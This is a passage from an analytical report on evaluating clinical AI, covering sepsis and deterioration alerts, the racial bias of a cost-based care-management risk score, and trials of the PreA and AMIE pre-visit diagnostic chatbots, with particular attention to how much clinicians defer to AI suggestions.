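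The alert's design may explain the result. According to a copy of the trial's registration on trials.co, the alert covered only children whose clinicians already had some suspicion of sepsis, in order to limit alert fatigue and needless antibiotics. This reduces false alerts but excludes the patients nobody suspects, who have the most to gain from an alert.

Some trials in adults had better results. Taj and colleagues describe one that randomly assigned 598 emergency patients with sepsis to either have or not have a machine-learning flag in their record and an automatic message sent to a pharmacist. Flagged patients received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that an alert in a Thai trial raised the share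 of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from about 60% to 68%.

Kosmidis and colleagues include an intensive care trial with a much larger effect, a reduction of 12.4 percentage points in the death rate. The trial had only 142 patients, so the difference amounts to about nine deaths, and a trial that small can easily overestimate a benefit.

The two emergency department results cover only patients with sepsis. Most patients these models flag don't have it, and some of them may receive antibiotics they don't need or get less attention from a nurse who is responding to another patient's alert. A trial that randomised and followed everyone in the department would also measure those harms.

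### An alert that calls a meeting

In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) studied an alert at Stanford Hospital based on the Epic Deterioration Index, a separate model that predicts whether a ward patient will get dangerously worse from any cause. When the score reached 65, the nurse and the physician both received a message telling them to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider what to do. Physicians there move between wards for much of the day while nurses stay on one, so the two might otherwise not have talked for hours.

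The researchers used the alert threshold of 65 as a natural experiment. A patient whose highest score was 64 is much like one whose highest score was 66, but only the second triggered an alert. If outcomes change abruptly at 65, the alert and the meeting are the likely cause. Among patients within seven points of the threshold, the alert reduced the share who needed a rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or resuscitation by 10.4 percentage points. In patients whose scores no clinician had seen, outcomes did not change significantly at 65, so a quirk of the score is unlikely to explain the reduction.

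The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 20.1 points. When the researchers included patients more than nine points from the threshold, the interval contained zero. The effect on deaths was close to zero, a reduction of 0.4 points, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

The patients also may not have been healthier. Staff decide whether to call a rapid response team or move someone to intensive care. A nurse and physician who have just met at the bedside may feel less need to call for help, and the count would then fall even if the patient's condition was the same. That could still be worthwhile because it saves intensive care beds, but it is a different benefit from preventing deterioration.

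The model was probably not the main reason for Stanford's results. In a comparison covering 362,926 patient encounters, *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* found that the National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can calculate on paper, predicted deterioration better than the Epic index. At their high-risk thresholds, the paper score gave a median of eight hours' warning, compared with one hour for the Epic index. Gallo and colleagues attribute the results to the whole intervention rather than the score. Using the paper score to trigger the same meetings would show whether Stanford needed the software.

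Results were less clear at a children's hospital system with a similar arrangement, where an alert prompted a bedside "sepsis huddle". *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) found that patients received fluids 17 minutes sooner than before and antibiotics about ten minutes sooner. Mortality did not change significantly, and the study had no comparison hospital.

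### Before switching the alerts on

A hospital can learn much of this about its own patients before any clinician sees an alert. In *silent running*, the software scores patients in real time and stores the results, and analysts later compare them with what happened to the patients. Mass General Brigham and the Boston-area hospitals both did this. Clinicians don't see the scores during silent running, so the scores can't make the alerts look correct by influencing who gets cultures and antibiotics.

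A hospital can use the stored scores to compare thresholds before choosing one. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity for Sepsis-3 was 9. It would have caught 82% of cases, with a median of 3.4 hours' warning, and flagged 21% of all patients. Averaged over the study's 168 days, that is about 250 flagged patients a day across the nine hospitals, about 29 of whom had sepsis. If a nurse needed ten minutes to assess each flagged patient, the assessments would take about 42 hours of nursing time a day. Raising the threshold would reduce the work, but most alerts would still be false, because the positive predictive value stayed below 50% even at scores that few patients reached.

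A single threshold also performs differently across age groups. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, a threshold of 25 detected 35% of sepsis cases among patients under 34 and 67% among those over 69. In the older group, it also flagged about a third of the patients who did not have sepsis. Nurses on a ward for elderly patients would therefore see far more false alerts than the hospital average, and might stop reading them sooner than nurses elsewhere.

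A hospital that wants earlier treatment can learn most by counting only the patients whom the model flagged before anyone had ordered a culture, antibiotics or lactate. At Michigan in 2021, a similar check reduced 843 apparent successes to 183. Analysts can also replay the stored scores with different rules for muting alerts and see how many hours of warning each rule would take away.

A hospital with several wards could then run its own stepped-wedge trial to find out whether staff respond to the alerts and whether patients do better. In wards that had not yet started using the alerts, the hospital would record them without showing them to staff.

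## A risk score that chose patients for extra care

Sepsis models can predict what clinicians do instead of which patients are ill. A score used to choose patients for *care management* had a similar fault, because it predicted spending instead of illness. Care management gives people with complicated illnesses extra attention, such as calls from a nurse between appointments. Places are limited, so many US health systems use software to pick candidates from all the patients they are responsible for, long before a consultation where a physician might suggest it.

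In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan published a study of one such score in *Science*. Optum, a health services company, sold the score, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*. Outsiders can rarely examine commercial software like this, but these researchers had the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large health system, according to *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary from NIHCM, whose foundation helped fund the study.

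### Enrolled, referred or never considered

In the Commonwealth Fund interview *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?*, Obermeyer says the health system ran the software three times a year. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* gives the cutoffs that divided patients into three groups. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically. For those between the 55th and 96th percentiles, the health system asked their physician whether they needed it. Patients below the 55th percentile were not considered.

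Out of 1,000 patients, about 30 would qualify automatically, 420 would go on a list for their physicians to consider, and the other 550 would be excluded without a physician seeing their names. The company estimated that the score screened 70 million people a year in the United States.

### Accurate about cost

The score predicted a patient's health-care costs over the coming year, though people thought of it as a measure of who was likely to get sick. Health systems don't directly record who will get sick, so the developers chose costs as a simpler *prediction target*, the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict. Costs were a plausible choice because sick people generally cost more to treat.

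Mr Harris and Mr Coleman are invented patients who both have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and heart failure. Mr Harris, who is white, lives near the hospital, sees two specialists and costs his insurer $9,000 a year. Mr Coleman, who is Black, needs two buses to reach the clinic, misses half his appointments and costs $5,000. The software correctly predicts that both men will cost the same again next year. If patients are enrolled automatically at a predicted cost of $8,000, Mr Harris gets the nurse and Mr Coleman doesn't. Mr Coleman's score is low because he has been going without care, which is a good reason to offer him the nurse first. To reach $8,000, he would have to become ill enough to need something expensive, such as a hospital stay.

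The bias arises because the two men's situations are not equally common among Black and white patients. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health-care organisations, mention poor insurance, lack of transport and evidence that doctors recommend less treatment for Black patients. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, 26% more than the 3.8 among white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney failure than white patients with the same score, and worse results for anaemia and cholesterol. The test results are useful evidence because they depend less on what a doctor chose to write down than a count of diagnoses does, although they still depend on patients being tested.

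The score was well calibrated for cost in both Black and white patients, so a hospital that routinely compared predicted with actual spending would have missed the problem.

### Two estimates of the corrected share

Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically but only about 12% of everyone in the study, so a hospital that checked for under-representation would also have found no problem. The researchers calculated that 46.5% of those who qualified would have been Black if Black and white patients with the same score had been equally ill.

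They reached that figure by simulating swaps, replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This is a good way to show how large the gap was, but it overstates what a better score would achieve. The swaps brought in only Black patients, although some white patients below the threshold were presumably also sicker than some above it. Ranking everyone by illness would let those patients in too, and the Black share would be lower than 46.5%. The simulation also used patients' actual level of illness, which a score has to predict.

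A second test gives a more realistic figure. The researchers trained models to predict different outcomes and checked which patients each model placed in the high-priority group.

| Prediction target | Black share of the high-priority group |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14% |
| Avoidable cost | 21% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 27% |

Avoidable costs are those that preventive care could have averted. Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions, with the rest of the method unchanged, nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

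Selecting a larger share of Black patients does not by itself make one prediction target better than another. If the programme's nurses mainly keep people out of hospital, avoidable cost may better reflect what they can change. A count of conditions also gives mild asthma the same weight as failing kidneys.

Counting diagnoses also leaves part of the original problem unsolved, as Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge, because a patient has to see a doctor to be diagnosed. Someone who never goes has no costs or diagnoses and would score low on every target in the table. One organisation they worked with faced this problem when trying to find people with poorly controlled diabetes. A model trained on everyone would have treated patients without a blood sugar test as if their blood sugar were normal. The organisation trained its model only on patients who had been tested, applied it to the rest,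 and planned to send home testing kits to those with the highest predicted risk. Untested patients may differ from tested ones in ways the model's data don't capture, but the kit results would show whether its predictions were right.

### What physicians' review repaired

Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news story reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The company said that cost was one of many elements in choosing patients, and that the most important was "the doctor's expertise". At least one customer, Partners HealthCare, did rely on physicians. The Boston health system, where Vogeli worked, mapped its high-scoring patients and found that many lived in some of the region's wealthier neighbourhoods. It kept the score but added clinical information, and had primary-care physicians decide whom to offer a place, according to a report on the blog Awesome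 Capital (2019).

The 2019 study examined whether physicians' judgement made up for the score's errors by comparing the patients the score favoured with those who entered the programme. Physicians had corrected only a small part of the imbalance, far less than a different prediction target would have.

Physicians were badly placed to do more. A physician going through her own list can see that Mr Coleman is ill, but not that he is sicker than a colleague's patient who qualified automatically. She also knows least about the people who seldom come in, whom the score also underrates. If doctors tend to recommend less treatment for Black patients, her judgement may be biased in the same direction as the software. And she cannot correct the score for anyone below the 55th percentile, because she never sees those patients' names.

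The result is therefore weak evidence of whether physicians deferred to the score. They might have ignored it completely and still left most of the imbalance in place. Asking some physicians to nominate patients before they saw any list would show how much the list limited their choices.

### The work with the manufacturer

The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in its own national data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they tried a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. This cut the number of Black patients' chronic conditions that the score failed to account for from nearly 50,000 to below 8,000, according to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*. Most accounts of the study describe this as an 84% reduction in bias.

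The figure may overstate the improvement in access for sick patients, because chronic conditions were both part of what the new score predicted and the measure used to judge it. This check would not satisfy *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before use. *RISED* requires a measure of need that is independent of the prediction target, defensible by a clinician, and drawn from outside the data used by the model. If no available measure qualifies, the audit counts as informative only. Blood pressure or kidney tests would have been a stricter test of the new score, and the researchers had already used such results to show the flaws in the old one.

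The 84% also comes from stored records. It does not show who received a place after the change.

### Removing race, and removing other inputs

Race was never an input to the model, so deleting it could not have solved the problem. The model used other information to predict which patients would cost less, and many of those patients were Black.

In some models, leaving race out makes predictions worse for Black patients. Obermeyer's example is a family history of breast cancer. Having none recorded is fairly reassuring for a white woman, but less so for a Black woman whose mother and grandmother had little access to doctors who might have diagnosed it. A model without race has to score the two records the same. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* illustrates how large such an effect can be. Removing race from its model would lower a typical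 Black patient's predicted risk by about three percentage points. In the group studied, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of white patients had a cardiovascular event within three years. Nobody uses that model to allocate care, but if a hospital did so without race, some Black patients near the threshold would lose their places.

Removing other inputs can help when the target is a poor stand-in for need. Suppose two patients each cost $5,000 last year, and one lives beside the hospital while the other lives an hour away. People who live far away use less care when they are ill, so the distant patient is probably sicker. A model that predicts cost will learn that distance lowers spending, and will give her a lower score. Including distance therefore improves the prediction of her costs but makes the score a worse guide to her need.

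Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove a general version of this in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. They consider a model in which the extra input simply adds to or subtracts from the score. Leaving that input out improves predictions of need if, among otherwise similar patients, it is associated with higher need but lower cost, or the reverse. They also tested the idea on data released from the 2019 study, and report in the 2023 preprint that a cost model with fewer inputs enrolled more Black patients than one with more inputs, whatever the size of the programme.

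It is hard to know which inputs to drop. To decide whether to drop distance, someone has to know, or assume, how it relates to illness. A hospital with good enough data on illness to check this could usually train the model on illness instead.

### Audits since 2019

Researchers found the same bias beyond this one product and health system. Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, used a nationally representative US survey and found that Black people in the costliest tenth of the population were in worse health than white people in that tenth. Models that they trained to predict high spending had the same bias. Obermeyer and his colleagues later examined scores at several private and government insurers, and he reports that all those predicting cost were biased. They also audited emergency triage and found that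 the Emergency Severity Index caught critical conditions more reliably in white patients than in Black patients.

A 2025 analysis, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, supports changing the target, but only for part of the population. It compares racial groups by how readily a model can learn from each group's data. Among patients at highest predicted risk, the groups differed clearly when the target was total cost (a difference of 0.47 on the study's measure). When the target was active chronic conditions, the confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.16, so any remaining difference was probably much smaller. But among lower-risk patients, Black and white patients still differed significantly on every target. An audit of only the patients at the top of the list would miss this, and patients further down depend on a physician to notice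 them or are not considered at all.

Later work has produced more auditing methods than audits of scores in current use. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026), for example, tests a way to find small groups of patients for whom a score's predictions are inaccurate. For the care-management score, it uses public synthetic data, which can show whether the method works but not how current products perform on real patients.

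A score with a sensible target can still be unfair. Some plans for rationing intensive care in a crisis estimate who will survive using the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which rates how badly a patient's organs are failing. Death is a much better target than cost because hospitals almost always record it. But *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a study of 166,751 intensive care patients in which SOFA and two similar scores predicted more deaths among Black and Hispanic patients than occurred. Under rationing, a patient with a poor predicted chance of survival may lose a ventilator to someone else. These scores could therefore harm Black patients by making them look sicker than they are, whereas the care-management score harmed them by making them look too healthy. The remedy here is to recalibrate the score while keeping death as its target.

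### From a place on the list to better health

Correcting the list may not much change who gets help. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* points out that patients offered a place still have to be reached, trust the programme and understand its language. Suppose a health system makes 1,000 offers, 270 of them to Black patients, in line with the best result in the table. If half of the Black patients and 80% of the others accept, 135 of the 719 people enrolled will be Black, or about 19%. These invented acceptance rates would undo most of the gain from the new target. The paper therefore recommends that health systems regularly report who has enrolled, compared with who needs care.

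The 2019 study did not measure whether anyone's health suffered. Powers, a co-author, told Nierengarten (*Using Algorithms for Population Health Management*, 2019) that there was "moderate quality evidence" that care management improves how patients rate their own health and sometimes prevents emergency visits and admissions. He thought it reasonable to infer that patients who missed out on care management had lost some benefit.

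A later trial makes that inference more plausible. *Proactive Care Management of AI-Identified At-Risk Patients Decreases Preventable Admissions* (2024) reports a stepped-wedge study in which 48 UCLA Health clinics introduced care management for patients flagged by an AI model. Preventable admissions fell. Because the trial tested the model and the programme together, it cannot show whether selecting different patients would have prevented more admissions.

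The sickest patients do not necessarily benefit most from extra care. Someone in the last weeks of cancer has great needs, but a nurse who helps people manage diabetes may do little for him. Mr Coleman might avoid a hospital stay if he had a lift to the clinic and help with his tablets. To find out who benefits, a health system could offer places by lottery to patients with a wide range of scores, including some from the half whom nobody now considers.

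## Chatbots that interview the patient before the visit

A pre-visit chatbot interviews the patient, writes up the answers and, in some versions, suggests a diagnosis before the physician has asked a question. The one that interviewed Mrs Doyle headed its summary "worsening heart failure". It could have helped her more than any other tool used that evening, because it had time to ask about her calf and her coach journey. But a chatbot like this could also do more harm than a triage note that names a diagnosis, because a full page of history can make a wrong diagnosis look well supported.

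In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called PreA, short for "pre-assessment", at two large hospitals in western China. Many patients there see a specialist without first seeing a primary care doctor, so the specialist has no referral letter. PreA takes the history a primary care doctor would have taken and writes the letter.

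### From a conversation to a referral report

The patient or a relative talks or types to PreA on a phone. The chatbot runs on GPT-4o mini, a small LLM from OpenAI. It first asks about symptoms, past illnesses and family history, aiming to finish within eight to ten exchanges. It then produces one to three possible diagnoses, with evidence for and against each, and suggests tests. For Mrs Doyle, it might put heart failure first because of her medical history, but note that heart failure doesn't explain pain in one calf. A lung clot might come second, supported by her calf pain and coach journey.

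The specialist gets a report containing the history, diagnoses, suggested tests, treatment recommendations and a short summary. In the trial, the researchers had specialists read it on the patient's phone just before the consultation so that nobody could paste it into the clinical notes.

PreA lists evidence against each diagnosis partly to reduce anchoring. This can work only if someone reads the evidence, but specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, enough to read about 60 words at an ordinary speed.

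The developers refined PreA with patients, nurses, doctors and community health workers from 11 provinces. They also trained a copy further on recordings of 515 local consultations, which made it worse. In 300 simulated cases, the copy failed to offer a needed diagnosis 30% of the time and a needed test 39% of the time. It had learned the habits of hurried clinicians. Chan and Gruber feared a similar result if an algorithm imitated the average triage nurse.

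### One minute saved

Between February and April 2025, Tao and colleagues randomly assigned patients of 111 specialists to use PreA by themselves, to use it with help from staff, or not to use it. They analysed results for 2,069 patients, about 690 in each group. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA by themselves, 3.17 minutes for those who had help, and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it. Help from staff made no difference to consultation length, which suggests that most of these patients could manage the chatbot without it.

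The consultation is only part of the time involved. The table adds the rest, apart from waiting.

| Average minutes per patient | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's conversation with PreA | 3.51 | 0 |
| Specialist reading the report | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Consultation | 3.14 | 4.41 |
| Specialist's total | 3.39 | 4.48 |
| Patient's total | 6.65 | 4.41 |

The specialist saved a little over a minute, and the patient spent more than two extra minutes. *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Basu, 2026), a commentary on the trial, describes the saving as partly a transfer of effort to patients. The transfer may not have burdened them much, since patients at these hospitals waited over half an hour anyway.

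Participating specialists also saw more patients per shift than similar colleagues outside the trial (28.5 compared with 24.8). This comparison was not randomised, and PreA could explain the difference only under generous assumptions. Each specialist saw an average of about 12 patients who had used PreA. If all 12 came on the same shift, the specialist would have saved about 13 minutes, enough to see three or four more patients. If they were spread over several shifts, most of the difference must have another cause. For instance, recruiters approached patients in waiting rooms and may have found more of them at busy clinics.

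A shorter consultation is not necessarily a better one, especially when consultations already lasted under five minutes. A specialist can finish sooner by skipping questions the patient has already answered, which loses nothing, or by accepting the first diagnosis on the report without looking for others. The trial measured no outcome that could distinguish between these cases. Basu points out that it did not check diagnoses against a reference standard, count repeat visits or record harm to patients.

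### A report with two facts in it

In the trial, specialists rated "care coordination" on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average rating was 3.69 when the patient had used PreA alone and 1.73 when the patient had not used it, which Tao and colleagues call a 113% increase.

The specialists rated how much the report helped them care for the patient. For patients who hadn't used PreA, the report contained only age and sex. Almost any history would have helped more than that, even one the patient wrote on a form. The ratings therefore can't show that PreA collects information well, only that specialists prefer some information to almost none. The researchers also couldn't hide which kind of report a specialist was reading, so specialists' opinions of chatbots could have influenced their ratings.

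The percentage makes the gap look even larger. Basu objects that it depends on an arbitrary denominator. If the five answers had been numbered from 0 to 4, the averages would have been 0.73 and 2.69, an increase of 268%. A rise of about two points on a five-point scale is a fairer description.

A nearly blank report represents usual care at these hospitals, so it is a reasonable comparison for a manager deciding whether to introduce PreA, but a poor one for finding out what the AI contributes. The time saved is also hard to attribute to the AI, because a paper questionnaire might have shortened consultations too.

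Patients also found communication easier with PreA (3.99 compared with 3.44), but they knew whether they had used it. Tao and colleagues defend the patients' ratings on three grounds: the objective measure of time also improved, the clinical notes did not differ between groups, and consultations without PreA were of normal length. The first point is fair, but the second is hardly relevant, since patients can rate a conversation generously whatever the doctor writes down. The third shows only that the control group was not unusually slow. Basu finds the arguments reasonable but thinks novelty and extra attention could still explain some of the improvement.

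Google researchers made a more demanding comparison in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). They gave US adults either a chatbot with a structured plan for preparing them or a plain chatbot running on the same LLM. Among survey respondents, 74% of those given the structured version felt prepared, compared with 57% of those given the plain one. Patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, which is a reason not to treat patients' approval as a sign of clinical quality. The trial did not examine physicians' decisions at the visits.

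### Notes that a classifier could not tell apart

Tao and colleagues planned from the start to check whether specialists were deferring to PreA. They drew a random sample of 876 clinical notes, 576 from visits with PreA and 300 without. They trained a classifier on two-thirds of the notes to identify which visits had used PreA, then tested it on the remaining third.

The classifier failed, with an F1 score (which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value) of 0.57. Tossing a coin for each note would have scored about the same, because about two-thirds of the notes came from PreA visits. The researchers also found no significant differences in the content of the histories and physical examinations, or in the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments. They call the classifier result "compelling evidence against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content".

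This result is good evidence that the specialists did not copy PreA's reports into their notes. The reports were much fuller than the specialists' usual notes, so notes that copied them would have stood out. A large change in the same direction for most patients, such as twice as many tests, would probably have shown up too. But the researchers had made copying difficult by putting the report on the patient's phone, so the result may not hold at a hospital where the report goes straight into the record.

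Deference without copying is much harder to detect by comparing notes. Suppose 100 breathless patients see specialists who have no report, and the specialists diagnose heart failure in 80 and a lung clot in 20. PreA would also name heart failure in 80 and a clot in 20, but it would name a clot in 15 of the patients the specialists diagnosed with heart failure, and heart failure in 15 of those they diagnosed with a clot. If the specialists read PreA's reports and adopted every suggestion, 30 patients would get a different diagnosis, but the hospital would still have 80 notes about heart failure and 20 about clots. A count of diagnoses would show no difference, and a comparison of the two sets of notes could easily show none either.

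The example is extreme because PreA names each illness exactly as often as the specialists do. If it named clots twice as often, deference would be detectable because the specialists would diagnose more clots. But a chatbot about as accurate as the specialists will tend to produce a similar mix of diagnoses, and specialists have more reason to defer to it than to a less accurate one.

About 24% to 31% of the specialists' notes also had nothing recorded in the category being compared with PreA's reports. Blank entries look the same after a PreA visit as after any other, so they make real differences harder to find. They may also have hidden the most interesting cases, if specialists wrote less when they were unsure or in a hurry.

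The specialists agreed with PreA's diagnosis in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in 2.8% to 5.7%, depending on the category. In the rest, the notes recorded no diagnosis. Among notes that did record one, agreement was at least 92%. Either PreA was nearly always right, the specialists were deferring to it, or the definition of agreement was lenient (it included any diagnosis that the raters accepted as a reasonable alternative). Many of the patients may also have already known what was wrong with them when they arrived.

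The researchers could have learned more about whether PreA's reports influenced specialists' diagnoses by having the control patients talk to PreA too and withholding the reports from their specialists. If specialists agreed with PreA 92% of the time after seeing the report and 75% of the time without it, the report must have influenced some diagnoses. The sepsis trial in Colorado hid alerts in a similar way.

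The specialists' answers suggest that the reports did have some influence. At the end of their shifts, 72 of the 111 said that PreA was useful for their decisions. Of those 72, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions among the most valuable features, and 56 named the history. They may have liked seeing their own opinions confirmed. If that doesn't explain their answers, the suggestions probably changed some decisions.

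Basu rightly argues that failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than directly measuring when physicians adopt, modify or reject a suggestion. Also, if PreA's reports really left every decision unchanged, they can't have corrected any mistakes.

The trial did not check any diagnosis against the patient's actual condition. Expert raters scored PreA's diagnoses at 4.49 out of 5 and the specialists' at 2.49, but this comparison included blank notes. It also left out the cases in which PreA and the specialist disagreed, which are the ones needed to tell which was right more often. PreA's developers also have a commercial interest in the result. Basu notes that they are discussing licences for PreA and that Tencent, a Chinese technology company, provided technical support.

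### AMIE in a Boston clinic

A smaller study, which had no control group, did compare a chatbot's diagnoses with doctors' final diagnoses. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. One hundred patients with urgent appointments typed their answers to AMIE up to five days before the visit. AMIE took a history, checked its understanding with the patient and gave a list of possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. The clinician received the transcript and a summary.

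A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen. The physician had to stop the chat if there was an immediate risk of harm to anyone, if AMIE was causing the patient serious distress, if its advice could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Nobody had to stop a conversation, but supervisors spoke to patients on three occasions. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming.

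Zero stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The patients were also at fairly low risk. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer, which is probably one reason they were younger than the clinic's usual patients. The supervisor spoke to each patient afterwards and could correct mistakes before the appointment. An unsupervised AMIE would have none of these protections, and the study didn't test whether it can recognise an emergency.

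Two conversations were left out of the study because the patients told AMIE about something other than the reason for the visit in the clinic's records, a pregnancy-related problem in one case and a mental health problem in the other. This counts somewhat in AMIE's favor, since a physician who had only the recorded complaint would have started with the wrong subject.

Ninety-eight patients went on to their appointments. Eight weeks later, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed the charts and settled on a final diagnosis for each patient. That diagnosis was first on AMIE's list in 56% of cases, among the first three in 75% and among the first seven in 90%.

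These figures may be too high, because the clinicians could read AMIE's list before making their own diagnoses. For example, AMIE might put bronchitis first for a patient whose cough is in fact caused by mild asthma. If the clinician agrees and orders no tests, and the cough improves for a while, bronchitis goes in the chart. Reviewers relying on the chart then accept that diagnosis, and AMIE counts as correct. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test had confirmed the diagnosis, and AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in those cases than in the other 46. Deference would produce that pattern, but so would a large number of easy cases that need no test, such as colds and strained backs. AMIE's accuracy was still high in the cases with a confirming test, so its influence on the clinicians can't explain most of its success.

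Brodeur and colleagues also had physicians rate AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans against those of the clinicians, without knowing which were which. The ratings did not differ significantly for the quality of the diagnoses or for the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the clinicians' plans were rated more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient, consult the medical record and read AMIE's conversation. The comparison therefore can't show how good their diagnoses would have been without AMIE.

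### What the clinicians said had changed

The clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. For 16 of those, they said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. Staff sent these by email, and some arrived too late to be convenient. For the other 44 visits, the clinicians were asked whether the chat might have changed what they did.

| Did the chat change the clinician's behaviour? | Share of 44 visits |
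|---|---|
| Definitely | 21% |
| Probably | 36% |
| Probably not | 11% |
| Definitely not | 7% |
| Undecided or no answer | 25% |

The first two rows add up to 57%, or 25 visits. This is much less reassuring than the result from PreA's notes, but the measure is also much looser. A clinician could answer "definitely" after adopting AMIE's diagnosis or after asking one extra question because of the summary. Clinicians may also have been influenced without noticing. Nobody knows what the answers would have been for the 38 visits without a survey.

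In interviews, clinicians said AMIE had changed the visit from gathering information to verifying it. They compared its summaries to the work of a third-year medical student and said they had more time for counselling. Verifying is quicker than starting afresh, but it works best on what is already in the summary. A physician can check with Mrs Doyle that she has heart failure and gets breathless on the stairs, but if the chatbot never asked about travel, the summary will not include her coach trip for the physician to check. The supervising physicians, who had watched whole conversations, praised AMIE's thoroughness but warned about overreliance and diagnostic anchoring.

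In Google's own summary of the study, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) write that the study can't support quantitative claims about how AMIE compares with ordinary care because it lacked controlled comparisons. Google is working on a randomised study with Included Health, a US provider of virtual care, according to Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*.

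### A history with or without a diagnosis

Both PreA and AMIE gave the physician a history and a list of diagnoses together, so neither study can separate the effects of the two. Leaving out the diagnoses might keep most of the saved time and avoid most of the anchoring, because the physician would still get facts to reason from but not a suggested conclusion. However, PreA's specialists valued the diagnoses even more than the history, and a list that includes a clot could help a physician who hasn't thought of one.

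Chitla, Cui and Li (2026), in *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics*, registered an experiment in China that makes this comparison. Patients answer questions on a tablet, and chance decides which of three things happens next:

- the physician gets a summary of the complaint, history and earlier tests
- the physician gets the same summary plus a proposed diagnosis and plan, in the form of a complete draft note
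- the clinic follows its usual procedure without AI

The researchers planned to compare physicians' final diagnoses with an expert's, and to record whether physicians used, edited or discarded each draft. These are the two measurements most obviously missing from the PreA trial. The experiment was due to end in April 2026, but no results appear to have been published.

Even a clear result would leave some doubt about the cause. The version with a diagnosis also drafts the physician's note, so she might accept the diagnosis because she agrees with it or because she is short of time. A fourth group, with a proposed diagnosis but no draft note, would separate these reasons.

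The experiment is also small, with about 50 visits planned per group. If physicians were right 80% of the time with only a summary and 70% of the time with a suggested diagnosis added, a study of that size would probably miss the difference. Detecting it reliably would take nearly 300 visits per group. The average could also stay at 80% if good suggestions prevented some errors and bad ones caused as many others.

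The visits in which the software is wrong would be more informative. If it proposed a wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases, the group with draft notes would include about 15 such visits. The researchers could also have the software produce a diagnosis for the summary-only group, without showing it to the physicians, and count how often physicians in each group made the same wrong diagnosis as the software. Fifteen visits per group are too few for a precise estimate, but if physicians repeated the error in 12 of 15 visits when they had seen it and in 3 of 15 when they had not, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Vignette trials can plant errors to get larger numbers, but this comparison would use errors the software actually made with real patients.

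### Advice that arrives with the patient

Even if the physician's report omits the diagnosis, a chatbot still has influence when the patient has already seen its suggestions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, studied a chatbot that sent physicians no report. After patients at a public hospital in Sichuan booked an appointment, usually about a day ahead, the researchers randomly offered some of them a link to the chatbot. They compared 11,666 visits to the same group of physicians by patients who were and weren't offered the link.

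Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had the link. Offering it still reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from nearly 90%. The share with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from just over 20%.

Both changes were in the direction the chatbot advised. When it mentioned a test, it recommended the test without any caution 94.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics and 3.8% for traditional Chinese medicine. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to developers' fear of liability, since a drug that harms someone could lead to a lawsuit and an unnecessary test rarely does. They put the same patients' questions to six widely used LLMs, and all six recommended tests more freely than drugs.

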